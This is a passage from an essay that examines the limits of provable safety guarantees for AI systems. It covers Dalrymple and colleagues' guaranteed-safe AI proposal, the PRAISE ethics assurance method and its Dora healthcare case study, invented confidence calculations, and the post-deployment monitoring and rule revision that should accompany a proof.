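If a robot takes one step a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000 (both numbers are invented), the guarantee is about 87 percent for a day but only 36 percent for a week. This is a good argument for approving a system for short periods and rechecking it, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. But the value of ε has to come from observing how often the model is wrong, and the formula takes the specification as given.

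They also argue that if an AI is powerful enough to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then an accurate model of the world must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. A burglar needs to know only one way into a house, while an owner trying to secure it needs to know them all. Similarly, an AI could have a model good enough for one harmful plan, but a proof of safety needs a model that covers every harmful plan.

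Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and a regulator can more easily challenge a written assumption. But this is a stronger argument for writing assumptions down than for calling safety "guaranteed".

People are especially hard to model. Under the proposal, engineers can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what each person will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. People will sometimes act outside a narrow set, but if the set includes everything a person could do, such as suddenly diving under the robot's wheels, it may be possible to prove safety only for a robot that never moves.

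The prospects are better for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden DNA sequences avoids having to define harm in general, although somebody has to keep the list up to date.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a research programme on the idea. By 2026, language models could write many short programs with proofs that a verifier accepts, which is the kind of progress Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped for. But as Vempaty's group found, such proofs may establish very little. As proofs become easier to produce, getting the specification right becomes the main difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to help with that too, for instance by finding cases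 where two candidate specifications disagree, though people would still have to decide which one was right.

### Where a proof fits in a larger argument

Safety engineers rarely rely on one piece of evidence. They write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. The British offshore industry adopted assurance cases for safety after the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

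*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. Its template, PRAISE, starts with the claim that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its purpose and setting, which it defines as nobody affected being able to reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection counts only if it is reasonable, since people can object to anything.

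Separate arguments then cover the benefits to each affected group, the risks each group bears, and the limits on people's control over their own lives. The results feed into an argument about justice, which concerns whether the distribution is fair. An argument about transparency supports all the others.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless taxi service. Suppose engineers have proved that the taxi brakes for every pedestrian it detects. In PRAISE, that proof would support one claim near the bottom of the structure, that the company has managed the risk of injury to pedestrians. That claim would also need evidence about how well the taxi detects people in the rain.

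The proof would contribute nothing to the argument about justice. Porter and colleagues say that no group should bear only risks, that people who bear risks for little benefit should get compensation, and that nobody who bears a risk should face undue limits on their autonomy. A service whose taxis never break a rule could therefore still be unacceptable, because pedestrians gain nothing from it or because human taxi drivers lose their work without compensation.

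Adding a proof to such an argument also changes how certain its conclusion is. Once engineers have proved a theorem about a model, no later fact about the road can refute it, but a new kind of dark raincoat could undermine the claim that pedestrians are safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. A proof can directly support only the second kind.

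How much a proof is worth as evidence also depends on the main claim it supports. In *E-LENS* (2025), another method for ethical assurance, the main claim is that an AI model meets its defined ethical requirements. A proof could come close to establishing that, but the requirements might be poor. PRAISE's claim is much harder to establish, but it is the one people living with the system would care about. E-LENS also treats the argument about the model as part of a wider argument about the whole system.

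Porter and colleagues acknowledge that PRAISE has no settled way to measure psychological harm or lost autonomy. It also requires somebody to judge which objections are reasonable, and choosing that person is difficult.

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a real system called Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery, and decides who needs to speak to a clinician. In an early comparison with an eye specialist who didn't know its decisions, Dora had a sensitivity of 94 percent, meaning it missed about 6 percent of the patients the specialist would have flagged.

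A proof that Dora refers every patient whose answers it classifies as worrying would not help patients whose answers it misclassifies.

Over four workshops, the researchers found that they had examined the risks to patients much more thoroughly than the risks to clinicians, which a property about patient safety would not cover. If Dora takes all the easy calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out faster, and trainees may get less practice. Clinicians might also take the blame for Dora's mistakes, although they have little say over whether to use it and little chance to intervene once the calls have begun.

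The results were interim, and half of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Kaas and colleagues planned further workshops with a wider group. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) later included PRAISE as one of three parts of a broader method for AI in general. But the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page lists only the Dora study as an evaluation, so there is still little evidence of how well PRAISE works.

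### How much confidence does a proof add?

A rough calculation shows how much a proof can contribute. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a team is 99 percent confident in its proof, including the tools and the match between model and code. It is 95 percent confident that the system labels situations correctly, 80 percent confident that the rules cover the situations it will meet, and 80 percent confident in the priority ordering. If these are independent, the probability that all four are right is

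0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60

The table shows what happens when the team improves one part or another. In the first row, the team has tested its code but proved nothing, and is 70 percent confident in the code.

| Situation | Proof or code | Labels | Coverage | Ordering | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| With the proof | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
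| With a perfect proof | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Better coverage | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Better coverage and ordering | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The original proof raised the total from 0.43 to 0.60, so it was well worth having. Perfecting it would add only about one percentage point, while a modest improvement in coverage would add more than seven. A team that is good at proofs may be tempted to keep improving them anyway, because it knows how to and can tell when it has succeeded.

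The four parts are unlikely to be independent. A careless team may get both the coverage and the ordering wrong, and a thoughtful one may get both right. Without any assumption about how the parts are related, the probability that all four are right could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.80. It can't exceed 0.80 because the whole argument can't be more probable than its weakest part, and a perfect proof would not raise that limit.

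The figure for the ordering is also less objective than the others. Engineers can measure how often a camera mislabels a person, but 80 percent confidence that privacy should yield to safety is a moral opinion. A resident with only 40 percent confidence in the same ordering would get a total of 0.30. The 0.60 is also not the probability that the robot behaves well on a given night, because the robot may not meet a situation that night that exposes a flaw.

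### What should come with a proof

Scenario tests can raise confidence in the rules' coverage and ordering, especially if people other than the rule writers choose the scenarios. But they happen before the system comes into contact with most of the people it will affect, so the team also needs to monitor it in use.

If ALMI's log records only whether the robot obeyed the fall rule, it will show perfect compliance even in the month when a confused woman spends a night on the floor. So the log should also record what happened to each person after they refused help. If 300 people refuse help and none of them comes to serious harm, the team can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious harm is below 1 percent, provided that later cases resemble those 300.

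Monitoring can also test the assumptions behind the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and disabling the AI if they appear. They point out that nobody can safely switch off a car's controller on a motorway, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe stop. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again.

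None of this helps unless somebody can change the rules. In Porter and colleagues' taxi example, residents might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit. ALMI's team could likewise commit in advance to reviewing the fall rule if any user who refused help spends more than an hour on the floor. Without such a commitment, the manufacturer can dismiss each accident as an exception.

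After the team changes the rule, engineers can rerun the model checker, perhaps in minutes. Replacing the evidence from use takes much longer, because all 300 of those refusals happened under the old rule.
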